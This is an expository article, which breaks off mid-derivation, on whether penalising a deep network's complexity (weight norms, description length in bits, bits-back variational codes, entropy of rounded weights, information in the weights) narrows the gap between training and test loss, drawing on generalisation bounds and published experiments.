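# Does penalising model complexity close the gap between training and test loss in deep networks?

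## What the gap is and how complexity is counted in bits

A deep network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct answers. The network usually does somewhat worse on examples outside that set, and the difference between the two scores is called the generalisation gap.

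Statisticians have long taken a wide gap between training and test loss as a sign that a model is too complex for its data, meaning it has fitted accidents of the training examples as well as the real pattern. This suggests adding a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises, which should produce a simpler model. In practice, the penalty is usually on the size of the weights. In a smaller body of research, it is instead on the number of bits needed to describe the network, or a related quantity.

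A complexity penalty may lower the network's complexity, narrow the gap between training and test loss, or improve performance on new examples. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### Loss, gap and penalty

A loss measures how wrong an output is. The simplest loss is the error rate, the share of wrong answers. Training more often uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This loss is almost zero when the network is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

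Training loss is the average loss on the examples used for training. Test loss is the average loss on new examples from the same source. The gap is test loss minus training loss. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. The extra errors it makes on Twitter come from the change of source, so they are not part of the gap.

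A penalised objective has the form

$$\text{training loss} + \beta \times \text{complexity},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. If "complexity" is a measure of the size of the weights, the added term is a norm penalty. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights and L2 adds up their squares. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, amounts to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent.

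Test loss equals training loss plus the gap, so a penalty lowers test loss only if it narrows the gap by more than it raises training loss. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) note in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* that training loss and the gap are generally hard to minimise together. The invented numbers below show possible outcomes for a task with two equally common classes.

| Penalty weight | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
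|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| moderate | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| very heavy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The figure 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the cross-entropy of a network that gives each class a probability of one half whatever the input. The heavy penalty has made the network ignore its input, so it does equally badly on training and test examples and the gap is exactly zero. Ranking the three networks by gap would put this one first, even though its test loss is the worst in the table. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the same point about the theory, that the gap gives no information about how high or low either error is.

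*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives real examples of the middle row. It fits polynomials to small regression problems, penalising the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. Across three problems and a range of data sizes, the penalised 15th-order polynomial predicts new points at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. It uses the high powers only where they are needed to fit the data. This penalty relies on a polynomial's coefficients having an obvious order of complexity, which a deep network's parameters lack.

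### Entropy, codes and divergences

Counting complexity in bits starts from entropy, which for a random outcome with probabilities $p(x)$ is $H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

These numbers are limits on compression. A prefix-free code gives each outcome its own string of zeros and ones, with no string the beginning of another, so a receiver can always tell where one string ends and the next begins. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) include the theorem that no such code uses fewer bits per outcome, on average, than the entropy, and a construction that comes close to this limit. In a good code, an outcome of probability $p$ gets about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so common outcomes have short strings. One can also treat a string of $L$ bits as a probability of $2^{-L}$,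 which later ties code length to the gap.

An object's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code. For example, identifying one model from an agreed list of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The most general version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the object. A very short program can print a million ones, but no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print a million random digits. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but it is possible to find an upper limit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) explains that a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the object, so their combined size is an upper limit.

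A two-part code describes data by sending a model, then the data encoded using that model. For example, if 1,000 coin tosses include 900 heads, sending them one by one takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code uses 10 bits for the number of heads and about 469 bits for the tosses, in a code built for that proportion, for a total of about 479. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses the same scheme with nine candidate codes, where identifying the chosen one takes $\log_2 9$ bits, a little over 3, regardless of the length of the data.

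The minimum description length (MDL) rule is to choose the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. Adding a bit to the model is worthwhile if it saves more than one bit in the data. DeMoss and colleagues point out that memorisation doesn't reduce the total, because a lookup table cuts the data's description to zero bits but is itself as long as the data it replaces.

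MDL is also a penalised objective in disguise. If the training loss is cross-entropy measured in bits, then the labels of $n$ examples cost $n$ times the training loss, given the network. Add $L$ bits for the network and divide by $n$, and the quantity to minimise is training loss plus $L/n$. The penalty weight is $1/n$, with nothing left to tune, and each bit of model matters less as the data grow. (A prequential code gets to a total length without writing the weights down at all, by sending the data in blocks, each encoded with a model trained on the blocks before it.)

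Two more quantities come up constantly. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the expected number of extra bits per outcome when the outcomes come from a distribution $P$ and the code suits another distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

A code built for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss of the nine-in-ten coin, where an average of 0.47 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the coins changes the divergence to 0.74 bits, which is the average excess per toss when a code built for the nine-in-ten coin is used on a fair one.

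Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves, on average, in describing another. Zaidi and colleagues use a noisy copy of a fair coin toss as their example. If the copy is wrong with probability $q$, it carries $1 - h(q)$ bits about the toss, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. A perfect copy carries one bit, a copy that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits, and a copy with $q$ equal to one half carries none. Mutual information is an average KL divergence, so 0.53 bits is also the divergence between the 90:10 odds that someone would give after seeing the copy and the 50:50 odds they would give before.

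### Why a small weight can hold many bits

It is tempting to think that a norm penalty already limits information, since a network with tiny weights looks simple. A formula from DeMoss and colleagues shows what this leaves out. A single positive weight that can be at most $\lambda$, and whose value matters down to steps of size $\delta$, can take $\lambda/\delta$ distinguishable values. It can therefore hold

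$$I = \log_2\frac{\lambda}{\delta}\ \text{bits}.$$

A weight of up to 1, in steps of a thousandth, holds about 10 bits. A weight of up to 0.01, in steps of a billionth, holds about 23. The second weight's maximum is a hundred times smaller, but it can store more than twice as much information. Norm penalties reduce the maximum size $\lambda$ without changing the step size $\delta$. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay kept information in such fine detail.

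The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ is an extreme case. It has only one parameter, $\alpha$, but Sterkenburg and colleagues cite it as a family with unlimited capacity. For any number of suitably placed points, and any way of sorting them into two classes, some value of $\alpha$ produces that sorting. The digits of $\alpha$ encode the sorting, so counting bits would capture complexity that counting parameters misses. Conversely, a large weight can take few bits to write down if its value is simple, such as exactly 1,024.

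Counting complexity in bits also has a weakness, because the count depends on the code. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that one can always replace a code that gives a model a short description with one that gives it a long description, so no model is simple in itself. This dependence greatly affects what the mathematics can show.

### A ceiling on the gap from code length

A theorem with a short proof connects description length to the gap. Suppose the loss is the error rate and the $n$ training examples are drawn independently from one distribution. "Test loss" here means the exact error rate over that distribution.

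Start with one model, chosen before anyone has seen the data. Its training loss is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones, like the share of heads in $n$ tosses, and the expected value of that average is the test loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits the chance of an unlucky sample:

$$\Pr\left[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \ge \varepsilon\right] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

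If we set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.0055, or about half a percentage point.

A trained network breaks the assumption because training chose it for doing well on these examples. In an example from Seldin, a learner predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, and it may use any table from IDs to answers. If the training data include at most half the students, some table always fits them perfectly, but it can only guess for the rest, so its expected error over all students is at least one quarter. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each table fixed in advance, but it does not apply to a table chosen because it fits the training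 data.

To fix this, we make the inequality hold for all models at once. By the union bound, the probability that it fails for at least one model is at most the sum of the probabilities that it fails for each. So we assign each model $h$ a maximum failure probability and require these to add up to no more than $\delta$. For a list of $M$ models, we can assign $\delta/M$ to each. Equal shares don't work for an infinite list, so we instead assign $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$ to a model whose description takes $L(h)$ bits.

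These allowances add up correctly because of the Kraft inequality, by which the sum of $2^{-L(h)}$ over all models is at most 1 in any prefix-free code. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses begins with a given string of $L$ bits with probability $2^{-L}$. Since no string in the code is the beginning of another, the sequence can begin with at most one of them. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

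Now put $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$ in place of $\delta$ in the result for a single model. Its logarithm splits into two terms, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model at once,

$$\text{test loss}(h) - \text{training loss}(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Seldin presents this as the Occam's razor bound, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) uses a version of it to derive a generalization guarantee from a network's compressed size. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) describes the PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces the code length with the KL divergence of a distribution over trained weights from a prior.

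For models with no training errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same weighting to prove that test loss is at most $(L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, which has no square root. Both bounds appear below for 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Description length | Ceiling on the gap | Ceiling if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 | 0.014 |
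| 10,000 bits | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 144,000 bits | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 32 million bits | 14.9 | 444 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last two rows are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing new. The bound becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The last row is an ordinary small network with a million 32-bit weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that the raw file can serve as the code when the number of weights and the bits per weight are known in advance. It also notes that making any other code of length $L$ prefix-free takes $2\log_2 L + 1$ extra bits, which is about 28 for a 10,000-bit model.

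A useful guarantee requires encoding the network in far fewer bits than its raw weights take up. Any code works if it is chosen before anyone sees the data. Wilson describes training the network by any method, compressing it, and entering the file size and training loss into the formula. For one network with millions of weights, this line of work gives an upper bound of 16.6% on the test error on a standard image task.

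The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap, so none of this shows that lowering $L$ lowers the gap. For example, the table is consistent with a 1,000-bit model having a gap of 0.07 and a 10,000-bit model having a gap of 0.01. A penalty that cut a network from 32 million bits to 16 million would lower the bound from 14.9 to 10.5, but both values are vacuous, so neither constrains the gap.

The description length $L$ also depends on the code. If we choose two 32-million-bit networks before collecting any data and assign them the codewords 0 and 1, each now has a description length of one bit and a ceiling of about half a percentage point. The networks and their gaps are unchanged. $L$ alone cannot determine the gap, because the gap depends on the function and the data, while $L$ depends on the function and the code.

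The theorem does show that if somebody finds a model with low training loss and a short description in a code chosen beforehand, its test loss is very probably low. This narrower result is still useful, and it holds whether or not a penalty produced the short description. Researchers disagree about how much it explains. Wilson holds that such bounds account for the success of large networks, because these networks fit real data and then compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, so the explanation rests on an assumption about the data. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both accept the theorem and both also need real tasks to be compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that this compressibility provides most of the explanation. They also point out that the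 lack of a guarantee is not evidence of a wide gap.

### The random-label experiment

Much of the modern interest in these questions goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on a dataset and on a copy of it with random labels in place of the true ones. With the same settings, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly or nearly so, even though those labels had no relation to the images.

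They then switched three usual safeguards against overfitting on and off: weight decay, data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops, and dropout, which blanks out random parts of a layer during training. The table gives error rates in per cent for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes. Inception and AlexNet are two network designs.

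| Network and data | Safeguards | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | cropping, weight decay | 0.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| | none | 0.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| | none, random labels | 0.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | cropping, weight decay | 0.1 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| | none | 0.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| | none, random labels | 0.2 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| Inception, ImageNet | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 7.8 | 22.2 | 14.3 |
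| | weight decay | 9.4 | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| | none | 0.5 | 40.2 | 39.7 |
| | dropout, weight decay, random labels | 8.8 | 99.9 | 91.1 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation, their term for such safeguards, is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". They judged it unnecessary because an Inception network trained without safeguards still classified about 86% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 10% for guessing, and almost 60% of ImageNet images, against 0.1%. They judged it insufficient because networks trained with safeguards still fitted random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10, so the penalty did limit what that network could fit.

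Safeguards can be useful without being necessary. On ImageNet, the full set cut the gap from 40 points to 14 and nearly halved the test error. The gap and test loss should be reported separately, because a worse fit to the training data can narrow the gap. Weight decay alone narrowed the ImageNet gap by 16.3 points, but more than half of that came from an 8.9-point rise in training error, and test error fell by only 7.4 points. On CIFAR-10 its effect was small, raising Inception's test accuracy by 0.3 points without cropping and lowering it by 0.3 with cropping.

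The size of the weights did not predict performance in the same paper's simpler models either. Zhang and colleagues used a linear method to fit handwritten digits exactly. Changing how they prepared the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

The result conflicted with older theory, which ties the gap to the capacity of the whole family of functions that a network can represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain the conflict. If training could reach only a simple family, networks trained on random labels would have had high training error. They fit the random labels and had high test error instead, so the family is not simple, yet the same networks do well on real labels. Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a precise measure by which these enormous models count as simple.

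Description length is a candidate for that measure, as Wilson argues in reply, because it belongs to the single trained network and can differ between the two runs. If a network reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes, anyone with the images can use it to recover the labels. No code can store random labels in fewer than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits each on average, so the network's description must take up about 166,000 bits. At that length the ceiling on the gap is 1.07, which is vacuous, and no valid ceiling could be below the true gap of 0.90. Real labels impose no such minimum, and a network that has found the pattern in them can have a far shorter description. The safeguards in the experiment did not penalise description length. Weight decay acts on the size of the weights, and the other two act on the images and on the network's layers during training.

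## Penalising the code length of the weights

Penalising code length requires a code for the weights. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number gives every setting of the weights the same code length, so training has nothing to reduce. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed a code whose length changes smoothly with the weights. In this two-part code, a sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors, so that a receiver who has only the inputs can reconstruct the correct outputs. Training minimises the total length of the two parts.

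Weight decay is a crude version of this scheme. If the sender rounds every weight to the same fine step and uses a code built for a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero, the number of bits needed to send a weight grows with the square of the weight. Hinton and van Camp considered it wasteful to give every weight the same precision, since a network may predict just as well when some of its weights are only roughly right.

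### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

They therefore trained a distribution for each weight instead of a single number, adjusting its mean and noise level to reduce the expected error plus the code length of the weights. A weight with noise of standard deviation 0.1 cannot store anything in its third decimal place, because the noise swamps it. More noise shortens the code for a weight, but it also makes the errors larger, which lengthens the code for the errors. Training therefore leaves less noise on the weights that matter to the output than on the rest.

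The bits-back argument explains why a noisy weight takes fewer bits to send, even though the sender still has to transmit a definite value. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on a coding distribution $P$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, one weight has the distribution $Q$, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The sender writes values in steps of $t = 2^{-10}$, or about 0.001.

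1. The sender draws a value from $Q$, using a stream of random bits to make the choice. This uses $-\log_2\left(t\,Q(w)\right)$ random bits, or 8.7 on average.
2. The sender transmits the value in the code for $P$, which takes $-\log_2\left(t\,P(w)\right)$ bits, or 11.5 on average.
3. The sender transmits the network's errors, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct the correct outputs.
4. The receiver now has all the training data, so it can run the same training algorithm and obtain $Q$. From $Q$ and the transmitted value, it works out which random bits the sender used.

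Those 8.7 random bits could have been part of some other message, and the receiver now has them. The sender can therefore subtract them from the bill, which leaves 2.8 bits for the weight. With a much finer step of $2^{-20}$, both figures rise by 10 bits and the difference stays the same. In general the net cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right] = D(Q\,\|\,P),$$

the KL divergence of the noisy weight's distribution from the coding distribution. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to a 1990 paper by Wallace. The same divergence is the complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound.

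For two Gaussians with means $\mu_q, \mu_p$ and standard deviations $\sigma_q, \sigma_p$, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. With the same $P$ as before, it gives these costs:

| Mean of the weight | Standard deviation of the noise | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.10 |
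| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the mean from 0.5 to 0.25 shortens the code by 0.14 bits, while doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens it by almost one bit. A norm penalty acts only on the mean, so it misses most of the possible reduction. In the last row $Q$ equals $P$, so the weight carries no information and its code length is zero.

### The peptide experiment

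Hinton and van Camp tried the method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. They deliberately used a small training set of 105 molecules and tested on another 420. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights. The coding distribution was a mixture of five Gaussians, fitted during training along with the weights.

Hinton and van Camp measured squared error on the test molecules relative to the error from always guessing the average. The network scored 0.967 without a penalty, barely better than guessing, and 0.286 with the code-length penalty. Weight decay scored 0.317 when they tuned its penalty weight on part of the training data, and 0.291 when they tuned it on the test set, which they called cheating. Most of the improvement therefore came from having some penalty, and the code-length penalty added a little more. It also needed no such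 tuning. They reported only test errors, so the experiment shows that test loss fell but not how much the gap between training and test loss narrowed.

When Hinton and van Camp applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and negative and set the output to the average answer. To avoid this, they started the penalty at 5% of its full value and raised it in stages. This produced a better network, but the one that output the average, with a relative error of about 1.0, still had the shortest total description. They called this a "serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights.

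The small dataset partly explains why the good network was only a local minimum of the objective. By the paper's formula for the code length of the errors, a network that cut the training error to 0.286 of the guessing level would save about 95 bits over 105 molecules. That is 0.18 bits for each of the 521 weights, so a network whose weights take more than this on average to encode has a longer total code length than guessing.

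### Variational and prequential codes on image labels

The code from noisy weights is now called a variational code. Hinton and van Camp's exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, replaced it with a sampling method that works for most networks. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, then measured how short a description this method finds. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the images.

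They compared the variational code with a prequential code, in which the sender and receiver both retrain the network after each block of labels, so the sender never transmits weights. The table gives each code length in thousands of bits and the test accuracy of the corresponding network.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
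| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two rows for stored weights come from other researchers' networks and leave out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network. The variational figures are from Blier and Ollivier's table. Their running text gives slightly worse figures of 24.1 thousand bits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

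Although training minimised the variational code length directly, the variational code was still twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and more than five times as long on MNIST. The variational code exceeds an ideal Bayesian code by the divergence between the learned noise distribution and the exact distribution over weights that Bayes' rule would give. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimiser may have stopped short of the minimum, or that independent Gaussian noise on each weight may be too crude an approximation. The ideal Bayesian code may also be long. They doubt that the choice of coding distribution caused the excess length, because several others gave similar results.

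If the variational code overstates the bits that a network needs, using it as a penalty discourages useful complexity too strongly. Consistent with this, the networks with the shortest variational codes were smaller than those that selection by held-out accuracy would have picked. The 27-point difference in accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not isolate this harm, because the network with the best prequential code was a larger design and its training included data augmentation and other aids.

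The prequential code can't simply serve as the penalty instead. It assigns a length to a whole training procedure, so it has no term that gradient descent could lower by changing a particular weight. It also measures generalisation almost directly, since each block's code length is the loss on labels that the network has not yet trained on. Blier and Ollivier note that a model which generalises well at every dataset size will compress well, so in this code the short description is a result of good generalisation.

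They interpreted the prequential length minus the final network's training loss, in bits, as the information that the trained weights hold about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made this precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proving that this excess is, on average, at least the description length of the weights in a code based on which weights the training procedure tends to produce. Their proof assumes that the network fits its training labels well, but that its weights do not come close to identifying those labels. They could not check this condition directly. The excess also closely tracked the gap between training and test loss across several hundred networks. This is partly to be expected, because the excess is a sum of losses on unseen examples minus a training loss, which is already nearly a gap of that kind.

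Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, gave the variational penalty a more flexible form, with mixtures of Gaussians for both the weights and the coding distribution. They trained Transformers, the design behind most language models, to decide whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. All the networks fitted the training strings perfectly. Accuracy on test strings from outside the training distribution was 56.4% with ordinary training and 60.4% with the penalty, where 50% is guessing. (These strings come from a different source, so this is not the gap in the strict sense.)

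The penalised network still took 2.8 million bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues also set the weights by hand to implement a correct procedure, and that network needed only about 870 bits and scored 100%. So the objective favoured a network that generalises, but training from a random start never reached it. In a simpler test network, they saw the coding distribution collapse to a single peak, although a short code needed several narrow ones. Hinton and van Camp had the opposite problem, because their shortest description was of a useless network. Shaw and colleagues write that work on compressible networks has not yet led directly to penalties that reliably improve generalisation.

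### Penalising the entropy of rounded weights

Engineers also shorten the description to fit networks onto phones and other small devices. They usually quantise the weights, rounding each one to a value from a short list, and then give common values short codewords. By the coding theorem, the average code length per weight is close to the entropy of the values' frequencies. If 90% of the weights are 0 and 5% each are 0.1 and −0.1, the entropy is 0.57 bits per weight. Multiplying every value by 100 would leave the entropy unchanged, so this penalty does not depend on the size of the weights.

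Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on the objective

$$-\log_2 p(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs}, W) + \alpha\, n H(\mu),$$

where $n$ is here the number of weights, $\mu$ is the set of frequencies with which the listed values occur, and $H(\mu)$ is the entropy of those frequencies. The first term is the cost of the labels in bits, and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight.

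Gradient descent cannot use this entropy directly. Moving a weight from 0.04 to 0.03 changes no frequency if it rounds to 0 either way, so the gradient is zero. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore let each weight belong partly to every value on the list, in proportions that fall off with distance along a Gaussian curve. If the list contains only 0 and 0.1 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 0.04 belongs 60% to 0 and 40% to 0.1. Moving it to 0.03 changes the split to 69% and 31%. Averaging these proportions over all the weights gives smooth frequencies, and so a smooth entropy. The training loss becomes an average over random roundings, which Wiedemann and colleagues approximated by adding noise inside each layer. After training, each weight takes its most probable value.

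Wiedemann and colleagues started from trained networks and raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero to a value below 1. In a second version, they first removed many weights with sparse variational dropout. The table gives test error, with the factor by which the network shrank in brackets. LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5 are small networks for MNIST, and VGG is a 15-layer network for CIFAR-10. The last three rows give results they quote for other methods. Deep Compression prunes and rounds a trained network, and the other two developed from the variational approach.

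| Method | LeNet-300-100 | LeNet-5 | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | 2.24% (102×) | 0.97% (235×) | 14.27% (95×) |
| Weight removal, then entropy penalty | 1.80% (92×) | 0.90% (209×) | 10.91% (71×) |
| Deep Compression | 1.58% (40×) | 0.74% (39×) | |
| Sparse variational dropout | 1.92% (68×) | 0.75% (280×) | 7.30% (65×) |
| Bayesian compression | 1.80% (113×) | 1.00% (771×) | 9.20% (116×) |

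Wiedemann and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, which is fair for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. Their table has no uncompressed baseline, but the VGG design comes from a post titled "92.45% on CIFAR-10 in Torch", which implies an error of about 7.5%. Compared with that figure, the entropy penalty raised test error by roughly 7 points, or 3 when weights were removed first. They suspect that the smoothing caused the increase. They had conjectured that the loss after rounding would end up below the smoothed loss that training minimises. This held on the small networks but not on VGG, where training was therefore reducing a quantity that was no longer an upper bound on the final network's loss.

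In *BackSlash*, Wu, Wen and Han (2025) apply a similar penalty to language models during training. They estimate the bits per weight from a family of bell-shaped curves, $p(\theta) \propto e^{-c|\theta|^{\nu}}$, in which the exponent $\nu$ sets the shape. The code length of a weight is the negative logarithm of its probability, so up to constants the penalty is the average of $|\theta|^{\nu}$. They re-estimate $\nu$ from the weights at every training step. They report memory savings of 60% to 90% without loss of accuracy, and better generalisation when the penalty coefficient is small.

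A 90% saving is a factor of 10, well short of the factors on MNIST, but the accuracy held up better than on Wiedemann and colleagues' VGG network. But BackSlash is weaker evidence about the effect of counting bits, because its penalty is close to a norm penalty with an adjustable exponent $\nu$. The penalty is L1 at $\nu = 1$ and L2 at $\nu = 2$, and three of the four existing language models that Wu and colleagues measured had exponents between 1.26 and 1.54. The improvement in generalisation may therefore be the ordinary benefit of shrinking weights.

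Work from 2026 mostly aims to preserve accuracy. *Soft Quantization* (2026) adds a term during fine-tuning that pulls weights into clusters, and reports how much test accuracy falls for a given number of bits per weight. The task loss rises at first and then gradually stabilises.

### Bits that never affected the function

These results count against the simple hypothesis that every bit of a network's description adds to the gap. In the LeNet-5 experiments above, one method compressed the network 39-fold with a test error of 0.74%, and another compressed it 771-fold with a test error of 1.00%. In Blier and Ollivier's table, the compressed CIFAR-10 network uses about a thirtieth as many bits as the 32-bit one and is 0.4 points more accurate. Networks like these usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so the test error is nearly the whole gap. If stored bits caused the gap, removing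 97% of them should have visibly narrowed it.

The natural reply is that the removed bits were noise. Training leaves each weight with 32 bits, but the later ones may just reflect the starting weights and the order of the examples, with no effect on the output. If so, the network already had a short description before it was compressed. *Float8@2bits* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It lowers the entropy of a trained network's rounded weights using only the weights, without any data, so it has no way to target bits that record particular training examples.

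*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how many bits of the weights matter. It uses the local learning coefficient, which reflects how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. In Pythia, a family of open language models, this coefficient was closely related to how far the models could be compressed.

The reply seems right for most of the savings, and it leaves the theory intact, since the upper bound on the gap depends on the shortest description available in the chosen code, not on the size of the file. But it does not support using the penalty to narrow the gap. Removing bits that never affected the network's function changes neither the training loss nor the test loss, so a penalty can narrow the gap only by removing bits that did affect it.

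Blier and Ollivier report a case where the penalty closed the gap by stopping the network from memorising. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST with random labels, which a network can memorise under ordinary training. Under the variational objective, the information in the weights fell to zero and the network did no better than guessing, even on its training data. With true labels, the weights kept a large amount of information, about half of the total description length.

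At the full MDL penalty, memorising random labels can't reduce the total code length because, as with a lookup table, it only moves bits from the data to the model. With a lower penalty weight, memorising can lower the objective if the network stores the labels efficiently enough. Wiedemann and colleagues kept $\alpha$ below 1, so their objective did not rule out memorisation.

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so closing the gap could not raise accuracy above guessing. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, tested data with a real pattern, generated by a small, sparse "teacher" network. They trained a larger "student" network on these data and penalised its number of non-zero weights, as a stand-in for description length. The penalised students generalised better and needed fewer examples. In this set-up, a short and accurate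 description is certain to exist, because the teacher is one. On their image and text datasets, where nobody knows how short the true rule is, the main result was again a much smaller model with little loss of accuracy.

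## Penalising the information that weights hold about the training data

Some of the bits needed to describe a network come from its random starting weights or other sources besides the training data. These bits cannot explain the gap between training and test loss, because they would be the same for any other training set. A more selective penalty would count only the information that the weights hold about the data. The usual measure is the information in the weights, $I(W;S)$, the mutual information between the training set $S$ and the trained weights $W$. It is zero if the weights do not depend on the data, and large if someone could reconstruct much of the training set from them.

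### Two bounds on the gap

Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that a network's information in the weights limits its expected gap. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, restate the theorem, which for $n$ training examples is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

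The expectation averages over possible training sets and the randomness in training. The information is measured in nats, and $\sigma$ reflects how widely the loss varies from example to example. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can be set to one half.

The proof compares two ways of pairing networks with datasets: each network with its own training set, or each with a fresh set of $n$ examples. The KL divergence between these two distributions of pairs is exactly $I(W;S)$. Now take a network's test loss minus its average loss on the dataset in the pair. With its own training set, this difference is the gap. With a fresh set it is zero on average and rarely far from zero, because it averages over $n$ independent examples. If the two distributions are close, the gap must be close to zero too. A standard inequality for KL divergences makes this precise for any $\lambda > 0$:

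$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \frac{I(W;S)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

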